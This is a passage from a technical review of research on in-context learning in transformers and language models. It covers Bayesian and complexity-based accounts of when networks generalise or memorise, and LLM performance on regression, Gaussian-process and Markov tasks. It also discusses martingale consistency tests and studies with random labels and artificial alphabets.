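The second step of the derivation is less rigorous than it looks. It converts a fall in loss into an amount of evidence by dividing by the average loss of the predictor in question. Dividing by each predictor's own loss would cancel the difference between them and remove the loss term. The formula works only because γ is the same constant for both predictors and all pool sizes. The result is better regarded as a well-motivated guess that needs support from the data.

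No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compression. They write each predictor as a short Python program, add any data it needs, and compress the code and data together with four standard compressors. The memorising predictor, for example, needs the full table of urns. Their estimate of K is the smallest compressed size, in bits. It grows with D for the memorising predictor, because the table gets longer, but not for the generalising one.

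### When generalising gives way to memorising

The change comes when η = 0, at the time

N* = [ΔK / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose that α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 10. Then η = 0.1√N − 10, which is zero at N = 10,000. The memorising predictor has a probability of 0.7 per cent at 2,500 steps and 88 per cent at 14,400 steps.

With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so doubling the ratio of complexity to loss advantage (ΔK/ΔL) makes the network take four times as long to switch. For an ideal learner, with α = 0, the time would only double. More tasks usually raise the ratio, because the table of tasks gets longer and knowing it helps less. If ΔK doubles and ΔL halves, the ratio quadruples, and with α = 0.5 the switch takes 16 times as long.

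This explains the patterns in the map. With few tasks, memorising adds little complexity and improves predictions a lot, so the network memorises almost at once. With more tasks, the prior preference for the simpler predictor dominates early in training, so the network generalises first and memorises later, when the evidence outweighs that preference. With very many tasks, the switch to memorising may take longer than any practical training run.

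### The fit and the new predictions

Wurgaft and colleagues drew 72 maps with different network widths, prompt lengths and numbers of dimensions, each from 11 training runs. They fitted only α, β and γ to each map, on 80 per cent of its points and without using the network's weights. The mean R² was 0.97 in regression, the mean agreement 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation 0.97 on the urn task. The fitted probabilities also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the relative distances, which the fit had not used.

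Park and colleagues fitted the predictors' weights separately at every checkpoint for Markov chains. Doing the same here would take more than 900 parameters for many of the maps, and it could not predict a checkpoint outside the fit. The new formula can predict such checkpoints, but the remaining 20 per cent of points came from the same grid, so they mainly test whether it can interpolate between known results. Without α, the formula predicted far too rapid memorising, and without β it penalised complexity too heavily.

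The formula also led to predictions that earlier studies had not tested:

- *The course of the change.* Relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). It did so closely in the urn task.
- *A sharp boundary.* The network's behaviour should change fastest near η = 0. This also held, but the calculation used the S-shaped curves already fitted for the previous prediction, so it is hardly a separate test.
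- *Slower change with more tasks.* N* should grow more than in proportion to D. Checking this took 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The growth was indeed faster than proportional, but these two networks changed even later than predicted.

Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width, which suggests that larger networks penalise complexity less. But β was fitted separately for each width, so the formula does not predict how β depends on width.

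The formula implies that a network will end up fully memorising if that has the lower loss, but many runs with a constant learning rate levelled off before then. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some of them closer to the predicted course. This fix was sensitive to the length of the warm-up, and in regression it worked with 500 steps but failed with 5,000.

### The disagreement over very diverse data

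Raventós and colleagues had found that, above their threshold, a network keeps approaching ridge regression throughout training. They trained their small network for 2 million steps, and with large pools of tasks its learning curves resembled those of a network trained on unlimited tasks. They also compared the weights of finished networks. Networks trained on large pools lay in the same basin of the loss landscape as one trained on unlimited tasks, while high loss barriers separated that network from those trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks. This suggests that networks above the threshold reach a different solution, rather than simply being slow to memorise.

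Wurgaft and colleagues say their own regression runs refute the claim. With 256 and 512 tasks, networks that still generalised after 100,000 steps had been approaching both predictors, but the memorising one faster. If the network in the earlier example moves from d_gen = 0.2 and d_mem = 0.6 to d_gen = 0.1 and d_mem = 0.45, it gets closer to ridge regression, but its relative distance rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

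Both findings can therefore be true, and "refutation" is too strong. The runs show that a network can approach ridge regression and still drift towards memorising, but not that a network above the threshold ever turns away from ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues think such a turn is likely after very long training. By their formula, however, N* can become so large that no experiment could distinguish a late change from no change.

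The growth rates the two groups report also seem to conflict. Raventós and colleagues found that the time at which a network comes closest to ridge regression grows roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, much more slowly than N* grows in the urn experiments. But a network starts to move away from ridge regression long before it is halfway to the memorising predictor, and the two studies also used different tasks and learning-rate schedules. Measuring both times in the same runs would show whether the formula gives the wrong growth rate for regression.

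### Limits of the account

The formula takes the two predictors as given, so it cannot be used to find a third. At N = 0 it wrongly predicts that an untrained network generalises almost perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors describes the network reasonably well, a cut-off they chose by eye. In the Markov task with four algorithms, the formula would need more terms to cover the choice between single-symbol and pair statistics.

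The size of compressed Python code is also only a rough measure of complexity for a transformer. In three of the classification conditions, networks memorised small pools although the formula predicted that they would generalise. Storing a short list of items is probably easier for a transformer than building a copying mechanism, but the two programs compress to about the same size. The team multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in these conditions, which corrected most of the mismatch. The need for this adjustment shows that compressed size can misrepresent how hard a program is for a transformer to implement.

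The fit also covers only prompts from training tasks, whereas generalising is useful in practice for new ones. The formula gives the memorising predictor the same weight p for every prompt. A full Bayesian calculation would revise that weight within the prompt, since a long series of examples that fits no stored task is strong evidence that the task is not on the stored list. It is unknown whether trained networks make this revision, and prompts from training tasks are not suited to testing it.

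### Complexity measured in the network's weights

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, avoid compressed programs by measuring complexity in the trained network. They rely on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. For a Bayesian learner with n samples, the theory gives the log-odds of memorising over ridge regression as approximately

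n Δℓ − Δλ log n

Δℓ is the loss advantage of memorising, and Δλ is the difference in a complexity measure called the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is an effective number of parameters, and it is low when the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights close to the trained ones and measuring the average rise in loss.

Here the penalty grows slowly with the data instead of staying fixed, and the evidence grows in proportion to n. If Δλ/Δℓ is 10,000, the preference switches at about 117,000 samples. Doubling the ratio slightly more than doubles the switching time, to about 248,000 samples, whereas the other formula gives a fourfold increase at α = 0.5. Carroll and colleagues use their formula only for qualitative predictions, because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference.

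The experiments used two-layer transformers and tasks with 8 coefficients, with training pools ranging from a single task to 32,768. All the pools shared one task, so every network could be compared on the same prompts. By the end of training, networks with up to 128 tasks had memorised, while those with 362 or more matched ridge regression. Networks with between 16 and 128 tasks first approached ridge regression during training, then moved away from it.

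To follow these changes without choosing the predictors in advance, the team combined the outputs of all the networks at all checkpoints and looked for the main directions in which they varied. The second most important direction corresponded to the difference between memorising and ridge regression. As the pool grew, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression on the way to memorising. This supports the choice of two predictors in the other account, although the two leading directions together accounted for only 27.5 per cent of the variation.

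The complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the pool size where transience began, as the theory requires. Beyond 32 tasks, it unexpectedly stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks had memorised their tasks incompletely. If so, the measurement does not give the complexity of the true memorising predictor, which the formula uses.

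The theory also predicts that every network should eventually memorise, but the networks with large pools never stopped using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have had too little capacity or training, that they may have lost the ability to change, or that gradient training may really differ from Bayesian inference. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

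### Next-token loss as a code length

Both accounts assume a preference for simplicity. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) finds such a preference in the training objective. It shows that the next-token loss equals the message length in prequential coding, a compression method that encodes each item with a predictor trained on the items before it. An item with predicted probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode.

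A predictor that starts with one pseudo-count for each of two possible symbols gives the successive symbols in the sequence A A A A A probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. Their product is 1/6, so encoding the sequence takes 2.58 bits. A predictor that started with the rule "always A" would need no bits, so all 2.58 bits come from having to learn the rule from the sequence. A more complicated rule would take more bits to learn. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that training on this loss minimises both the error and the complexity of the model learned from the context.

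This is the complexity of what the network infers from one prompt, as in Deora and colleagues' comparison of Markov chains of different orders. It leaves out what the network has to store in its weights. On familiar tasks, memorising even gives a shorter code length, because a network that has stored 64 tasks needs at most 6 bits more than one given the right task beforehand. The argument therefore explains why a trained network tends to infer simple explanations of a prompt, but explaining why it generalises before it memorises also requires a penalty for storing the pool.

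### What "Bayesian" means in the dispute

Raventós and colleagues call networks above their threshold non-Bayesian, while Wakayama and Suzuki titled their paper *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. The results are compatible because Bayesian predictions depend on the prior, and the two groups chose different priors.

Raventós and colleagues take the prior to be the finite pool of training tasks. Under that prior, a Bayesian network must match the memorising predictor, so a network that behaves like ridge regression does not count as Bayesian. Wakayama and Suzuki instead take the prior to be the distribution that supplies a new function for every training prompt. Ridge regression is optimal for a linear version of that problem, so approaching it counts as success. Their proof does not cover training that repeatedly reuses the same few tasks.

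Wurgaft and colleagues add a second level, a prior over the predictors themselves that favours the simpler one. A network can then have Bayesian reasons to prefer the generalising predictor even though that predictor has a higher training loss. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, if one grants that networks favour simpler predictors and use evidence slowly.

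Raventós and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues agree that a network can miss the optimum for its training pool and come close to the optimum for the wider distribution. The broadest use of the word is the easiest to satisfy, since a flexible enough prior can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal. The two-level account has content because it describes a whole map of training runs with three numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the runs that levelled off early are an exception to it.

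### Reading out a network's prior

All these studies infer a network's prior from its predictions, but different priors can lead to the same prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two coefficients and a single observation, x = (1, 1) and y = 1. One prior is normal, and the other puts much of its probability on coefficients near zero. Under both, the average estimate of the coefficients is (0.5, 0.5), so the prediction at x = (1, −1) is 0. Comparing average predictions would therefore miss that the most likely values of y at that point are near 0 under the normal prior but on either side of 0 under the other.

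Their alternative, predictive Monte Carlo, needs only the network's ability to continue a sequence. The researcher uses the network to extend a prompt many times, drawing each new item from its predicted probabilities, and then estimates the task from each completed sequence. In regression, this means fitting least squares to the prompt and the generated examples. The spread of the estimates shows which tasks are plausible under the network's predictions, given the prompt, and this is the network's implied posterior. Starting from an empty prompt gives its implied prior.

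One test used sequences of zeros and ones, with a uniform prior over the probability of a one. For a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the exact posterior has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18. The network's estimates closely followed the whole posterior, and with an empty prompt they were spread evenly, matching the prior.

Aswadi and colleagues then applied the method to urns, regression and Markov chains. With small pools, the implied prior matched the list of training tasks. As the pool grew, the implied posterior shifted from the memorising predictor's posterior to the generalising predictor's, and at intermediate sizes it moved back towards the memorising predictor's during training. The threshold and transience are therefore not artefacts of comparing predictions. With urns, the threshold was visible in the posterior but not in the predictions at the prompt length they used, so comparing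 predictions can also hide a change.

One result does not fit the picture of two competing predictors. When the prompt came from a new task, the implied posterior of a regression network trained on 8 tasks matched neither predictor. The network may do something else on such prompts, which the in-distribution fits of Wurgaft and colleagues could not have revealed, or the method used to infer the posterior may fail there. The method is valid only if the order of items stops mattering in the long sequences that the network generates, and nobody has yet verified that condition for a trained transformer.

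## Known functions given to pretrained language models

Researchers who train a small network on artificial tasks choose the distribution of tasks it learns from. A language model trained on text has a prior that nobody chose, and researchers can only infer it from the model's behaviour. They can still give the model the same kind of task by writing the examples out as text, then compare its answers with the best possible ones.

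### Numbers as text

The small regression networks received each input as a vector, whereas a language model receives a number as one or more tokens and must infer from the prompt that the text describes a function. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) wrote each example as labelled lines ("Feature 1", "Feature 2", "Output") and rounded the inputs to two decimal places to save space. Some models produced explanations before answering, so the prompt included an instruction to output only the number. In a separate check, the explanations sometimes did not match the predictions.

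In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave the model no instructions. They rescaled each series to lie between 1.50 and 8.50, so that every value had three digits, and separated the values with commas. The probability of a value is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.8 as the first digit, 2 a probability of 0.5 after 6, and 3 a probability of 0.2 after 62, then 6.23 has a probability of 0.08. Liu and colleagues could therefore check the spread of the model's predictions as well as their average.

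A high error is harder to interpret in a pretrained language model than in a network trained on regression, because the model may learn poorly from examples, handle digits badly, or be biased toward a different kind of function.

### Early results on regression and time series

Vacareanu and colleagues tested 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with 50 examples per prompt. In one linear task, only one of three inputs affected the output. The average absolute errors over 100 random datasets were as follows.

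| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The coefficient averaged 50, and rounding to two decimals shifts an input by 0.0025 on average, which alone would produce an error of about 0.125. Linear regression's error therefore probably came almost entirely from rounding, and Claude 3 Opus was close to the same limit. The comparison with random forests and gradient boosting is less impressive, because these methods do not assume a straight line and ran with default settings.

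Claude 3 Opus also beat gradient boosting on five non-linear formulas, two of them invented to reduce the risk that they had appeared in the model's training data. The language models did poorly on functions computed by random neural networks, which Garg and colleagues' transformer had learned well after being trained on them. Perhaps training on text prepares a model better for formulas that people write down than for arbitrary functions. Vacareanu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out contamination.

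Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-2, with 13 billion parameters, series from random Markov chains with four states. As the series got longer, the model's predictions quickly approached the true transition probabilities, and its error curve was similar to that of a method that counts pairs of consecutive states. Even the version with 70 billion parameters could not learn chains with more than nine states.

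Another test used the logistic map, a simple model of population growth. Each step adds a little noise to the current value x and then computes 3.9x(1 − x), a formula that produces a chaotic series. The effect of the noise depends on the slope of this curve, 3.9(1 − 2x). At x = 0.2 the slope is 2.34, so the noise more than doubles, while at x = 0.5 the slope is 0 and the noise almost disappears. The spread of the model's predictions followed this pattern.

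In most of the systems tested, the error fell roughly as a power of the series length, which Liu and colleagues call an in-context scaling law. Two kinds of random walk were exceptions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a stable long-run distribution. They consider memorisation very unlikely, because a thousand three-digit values can form 10³⁰⁰⁰ different series, while the training text has only about 10¹² tokens. That rules out recalling a particular series, but the training text could still have included the logistic map itself, so the random Markov chains are better evidence of learning from the prompt.

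### Functions drawn from Gaussian processes

A researcher can compute the best possible prediction for a much wider range of functions by drawing them from a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and so determines how smooth the functions are. For a query x, the Bayes-optimal prediction is

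ŷ = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

where k holds the covariances between the query and the examples, K those among the examples, y the outputs, and σ² is the noise variance. With the kernel x·x′, this formula reduces to ridge regression.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) used the squared-exponential kernel, which produces very smooth curves, and the Matérn ½ kernel, which produces jagged ones. The squared-exponential kernel is the same as the Gaussian kernel in the work on softmax attention. A length scale sets how far apart two inputs can be before their values become nearly unrelated. At length scale 1, the values at two inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.995 under the squared exponential and 0.905 under Matérn ½.

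Akata and colleagues report a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. Suppose the only example has an output of 0.04 and is 1 unit from the query. Under the squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, the correlation is 0.61. Half of the example's variance is noise, so the Gaussian-process prediction is 0.61 × ½ × 0.04 = 0.012. The nearest-neighbour rule, their other baseline, copies the output of the closest example and predicts 0.04.

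The experiments used 200 functions from each kernel at length scales 1 and 8, with one to four input numbers, each between 0 and 29. The models were Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Each prompt contained 0 to 49 examples, and error was the absolute difference between the prediction and the noisy true value.

On functions of one input, the models' error fell with more examples and generally approached that of Gaussian-process regression, faster for smooth functions than for rough ones. The models' error stayed well below the expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. Akata and colleagues interpret this as a sign that performance grows with the logarithm of model size, though they say that confirming it would require testing more sizes.

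For functions with a short length scale, the models beat Gaussian-process regression after a few examples, either by chance or because the regression was not quite optimal for those functions.

The nearest-neighbour rule may be too easy to beat. With the kernel and noise variances both at 0.001, always answering 0 gives an average error of 0.036. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the noise in the example it picks, so it can at best equal this error, when an example coincides with the query. Even predicting the function's exact value would give an error of 0.025, which leaves little room for learning. In a later part of the study, Akata and colleagues set the kernel variance to 1. If the test functions also had that variance, the nearest-neighbour rule would be much harder to beat.

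The models' errors were about the same for functions of four inputs as for functions of one. Akata and colleagues find this particularly impressive, but with four inputs a model can make the best prediction without learning much about the function. The nearest of 49 examples typically lies about 7 units from the query. By the paper's formula for the squared exponential kernel, the correlation at that distance is only about 0.05 even at length scale 8, so the best prediction is close to 0.

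Other model families did worse. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest, made errors far outside the range of the data, and only the 70-billion one sometimes beat the nearest-neighbour rule. The Gemma models did better, but both Mistral models did very poorly, the 24-billion one apparently much worse than the 7-billion one. Vacareanu and colleagues' success with regression therefore does not extend to every later model. Akata and colleagues also cite work by Nafar and co-workers in which performance depended strongly on how the prompt presented the examples.

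### An apparent preference for rough functions

To infer which functions the models were biased toward, Akata and colleagues calculated how probable the models' predictions were under Gaussian processes with different kernels. On functions of one input, the predictions were most probable under the Matérn ½ kernel and least probable under the squared exponential, even when the functions were smooth. The Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern. Taken at face value, this result suggests that language models are biased toward rough functions, while people appear to be biased toward smooth ones.

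Akata and colleagues then ran the analysis on predictions made by Gaussian processes instead of language models. Predictions from a squared-exponential process on smooth functions were also more probable under a Matérn ½ kernel, so the method failed to identify the kernel that produced them.

This happens because a rough kernel predicts a wider range of values, so a miss lowers its score less. Suppose a smooth and a rough kernel predict the same average, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.3. If the model's answer is 0.2 away from that average, its log-density is −5.9 under the smooth kernel and 0.1 under the rough one, so the rough kernel scores higher even though both predict the same average. If the answer is only 0.05 away, the smooth kernel scores higher, with 1.6 against 0.3. The score therefore partly measures how scattered the answers are.

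As a correction, Akata and colleagues added an extra variance to every kernel, estimated from the prediction errors under all of them. In some cases, this made the language models' predictions more probable under smoother kernels, but a bias toward short length scales remained. The evidence therefore only weakly supports the paper's concluding claim that the models are generally biased toward rough functions.

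A smoother Matérn kernel scored best with two inputs, and the squared exponential scored best with three or four. Akata and colleagues take this to mean that the models' prior adapts to the number of inputs. The width of the predictions could also explain the reversal. By their formulas, at length scale 8 and a distance of 7, the correlation is about 0.05 under the squared exponential and 0.42 under Matérn ½, so the squared exponential leaves more uncertainty when examples are that far apart.

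### Fine-tuning on smooth functions

Akata and colleagues next added small weight matrices to the Qwen models and trained only these matrices on smooth functions. They used either supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers or reinforcement learning that rewarded answers close to the true value. Both methods brought the models' error on new functions closer to that of Gaussian-process regression.

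The following scores are the average log-densities of the 8-billion-parameter model's predictions under the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8, before and after 2,000 training steps.

| Test functions | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Akata and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning shifts the model's prior, and they see some evidence that supervised training memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. But a log-density of −6,390 corresponds to a miss of about 113 standard deviations, so a few extreme answers may dominate these averages, and fine-tuning could raise the scores just by making such answers rarer. Akata and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, whose predictions became more probable under every kernel. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model,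 supervised training slightly lowered the score even on smooth functions. The lower prediction errors are stronger evidence that fine-tuning helped.

### Bayesian scaling laws

Another way to look for Bayesian inference is to ask whether it predicts the shape of the learning curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, consider a learner that chooses among M known tasks. Task m has prior probability ρₘ and gives each example a probability Pₘ. If all examples are alike, the probability of the next one after n examples is

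p(n) = Σₘ ρₘPₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘPₘⁿ

Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.1 and gives each example a probability of 0.8, while a wrong task has a prior of 0.9 and gives each example a probability of 0.2. The predicted probability starts at 0.26 and rises to 0.38, 0.58, 0.73 and 0.78 after one, two, three and four examples. The curve is S-shaped because the first examples mainly overcome the prior. For real models, Arora and colleagues multiply n in the exponents by a fitted constant, because one example may count as more or less than one unit of evidence.

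The first test of the law used small GPT-2-style networks trained on five hidden Markov models, which are Markov chains observed only through the symbols their states produce. The Bayesian law and three alternatives fitted the full curves about equally well. When fitted to only the first 5 per cent of each curve and used to predict the rest, the Bayesian law had a relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve. The fitted priors were roughly equal across the five tasks, as they were in the training data.

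On seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for the logistic curve. Most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian inference, but that they have not proved the models use it. The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' power law, since several kinds of curve can fit similar data.

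### The martingale test

A stricter test checks whether a model's successive predictions are consistent with one another. Suppose that a coin has an unknown probability of heads, with a uniform prior, and has shown three heads and one tail. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. After another head it becomes 5/7, and after a tail 4/7. Averaged over the two possibilities, the new prediction is

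2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

A Bayesian predictor's expected future prediction equals its present one, which is called the martingale property. Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3, and would move to 0.8 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. By its own probabilities, its next prediction would average 0.7, which is higher than its present one and so violates the property. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to language models' reasoning, where a Bayesian's change of belief should not be predictable from the earlier belief.

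Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by giving a model some observations, letting it generate many continuations, and checking whether the average generated value drifted. They also checked the correlations between generated values. A model failed if its results fell outside the range that a Bayesian predictor produced under the same procedure.

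When the prompt contained 50 coin tosses and the models generated 25 more, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. On normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task described in words, in which patients with a symptom were more likely to have a disease.

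Falck and colleagues also measured how much the estimates from different continuations varied. This variation should shrink as the prompt gets longer, but for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate. GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to that rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

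Falck and colleagues recognise that long continuations are a harsh test. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step will do so at least once in 22 per cent of continuations of 25 tosses and 63 per cent of those of 100. The researchers therefore give more weight to short continuations, where the failures on normally distributed numbers remain. They also suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coins.

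The test also assumes that the order of the observations carries no information. This is true of the coin, but a model trained on text may treat a string of digits as if it had a pattern. A Bayesian who thought the coin might change over time could fail the test too. The results are therefore evidence against Bayesian inference under the experimenters' assumptions, but they do not rule out Bayesian inference with a prior in which order matters.

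Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. On a common-sense question, the average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it. Unlike in Falck and colleagues' setting, the prompt contains the model's own answers and no data. Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the result may not apply to them.

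### How a good predictor can fail

A model can predict almost as well as the Bayesian predictor and still be inconsistent. Suppose that the Bayesian probability of a one is 0.6, and a model gives 0.65 when the examples come in one order and 0.55 when they come in another. The order should make no difference, so the model fails a consistency test. Yet its average log loss is only 0.008 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, which is about 0.97 bits. This difference would be almost invisible on a learning curve.

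In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point. The model's excess loss, averaged over all orders, equals the excess loss of its average prediction plus a nonnegative term that measures sensitivity to order. In the example, the average prediction is exactly 0.6, so all 0.008 bits of excess loss come from sensitivity to order. A model with a small excess loss cannot be very sensitive to order, but it can be sensitive enough to fail a precise test.

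The martingale test can also reveal a bias that an ordinary learning curve does not show. A learning curve measures predictions made from real observations, but the martingale test feeds the model's own outputs back into the prompt, so a small bias can affect all later outputs.

Chlon and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 zeros and ones, then measured their excess loss compared with a predictor that knows the true probability. It was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter one. A Bayesian predictor with the same data has an excess loss of only about 0.003 bits, though the paper calls such models competitive with Bayesian predictors. The smaller model predicts about as well as a Bayesian predictor that has seen roughly 30 observations.

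In a regression task with one input, the 7-billion-parameter model's average predictions correlated with the Bayesian ones at 0.935 after 25 examples and 0.988 after 100. Its excess loss fell from 0.39 to 0.13 bits. The averages were nearly right, but the predicted distributions still differed noticeably from the Bayesian ones, which a learning curve based on average predictions would not show.

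## Large-scale studies of in-context learning in language models

Most research on in-context learning in language models began with ordinary language tasks that the models could already do, to find out what the examples in the prompt contributed. Later studies went back to artificial tasks but gave them to pretrained models, with random symbols or invented words so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

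### Random and swapped labels

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its prompt or only recognised tasks it had learned in training. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and co-workers gave the examples random labels, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". The models often still classified new texts correctly, as Niu, Dutta and colleagues report in *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025). A prompt with random labels still shows the kind of text and the possible labels, which may be enough for a model that learned to judge reviews in training.

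In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and co-workers consistently swapped the labels on the prompt's examples, so that enthusiastic reviews were labeled "negative". They also tried labels with unrelated meanings. Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, while large models could follow the prompt instead. Shi and co-workers later attributed the difference to larger models' ability to process more features of the prompt.

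The results with random and swapped labels are compatible. Suppose a model weighs two rules, one with the usual label meanings and one with the meanings swapped, and assumes that 90 per cent of labels follow the true rule. If four of eight random labels match the usual meanings, the evidence for the two rules is equal, and the model's prior preference for the usual meanings decides its prediction. If all eight labels are swapped, the evidence favours the swapped rule by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. A model that still performs well with random labels may therefore also be able to learn new label meanings.

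Ordinary language tasks also carry a risk of contamination. Golchin and co-workers, whom Niu and colleagues cite, found that when a prompt with examples beat one without, performance correlated very strongly with memorisation.

### Nine tasks with artificial alphabets

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) uses computer-generated strings of symbols to keep language models from relying on stored knowledge. Under the paper's formal definition, a learner given examples from one distribution, P, has learned the task if, with high probability, its error stays below a fixed bound on inputs from any other distribution, Q. The definition does not restrict how the learner stores the examples, so in-context learning can qualify in principle, but experiments have to show whether language models meet the condition.

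The definition adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the main framework of computational learning theory. Standard PAC learning guarantees a low error only on data from the same distribution as the examples, so a method can learn in the usual sense and fail this stricter test. De Wynter nevertheless presents the adaptation as only a change of notation.

The experiments tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, with up to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. Eight of the nine tasks had yes-or-no answers. Five per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a task would score about 95 per cent. The table shows the highest accuracy of any model, the average accuracy across models with the best prompt, and the accuracy of the best of three conventional methods (a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small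 neural network).

| Task | Best model | Average | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain abcabb? | 96 | 94 | 87 |
| Does the path visit every node of a graph once? | 93 | 89 | – |
| Do these purchases leave the stated balance? | 94 | 81 | 84 |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Do these moves join two parts of a maze path? | 83 | 77 | – |
| Do these stack operations give the stated result? | 92 | 73 | 72 |
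| Do these moves lead through the maze? | 70 | 63 | – |
| Is one string the reverse of the other? | 77 | 61 | 72 |
| What balance do these purchases leave? | 20 | 16 | – |

On seven of the nine tasks, the models' average performance peaked at 50 or 100 examples, so tests with only a few examples can underestimate what a model learns from a prompt. The conventional methods beat the average language model on three of the five tasks where de Wynter compared them. But they were trained on 2,000 items, while the language models were given at most 100, so the comparison is weak evidence of which learns more from the same data.

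De Wynter also considers it a weakness that accuracy differed by up to 31 percentage points between closely related tasks. The tasks are related because finite automata, a class of simple machine, can solve them. But they are not necessarily equally hard to learn from examples. Finding a six-letter pattern, for instance, is plausibly easier than tracing a route through a maze.

### What the examples contributed

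Replacing the instructions with random words lowered accuracy at first, but with more examples, accuracy came close to the level reached with normal instructions. This is good evidence that the models used the examples. When the examples also contained reasoning steps made of random words, average accuracy was only 23 per cent, well below what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no task, mainly because many answers did not have the required format and counted as wrong. Counting these answers as wrong also makes the results with two examples look especially poor, so part of the gain from adding examples comes from learning how to format an answer.

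A test with GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with learning from examples. Its average accuracy was at least as high when all the examples had negative labels as with ordinary examples, even though the all-negative prompts had no examples of the other class. The task descriptions in most of the prompts may have supplied the missing information.

De Wynter tested the models on other distributions by changing the probabilities that generate the strings in four steps. Accuracy fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out its intermediate reasoning. Their average slope was −1.4, compared with about −0.5 for most other prompts. If the slope means percentage points per step, accuracy fell by about 6 points in total, a modest drop for what the paper describes as brittleness. The conventional methods also got worse on every task except counting zeros, so the problem is not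 limited to in-context learning.

The paper concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. In a milder alternative abstract on Microsoft's website, de Wynter calls it an effective paradigm with limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. The experiments left out reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before answering. De Wynter expects such models to do better on these tasks but still struggle with complex tasks and changed distributions.

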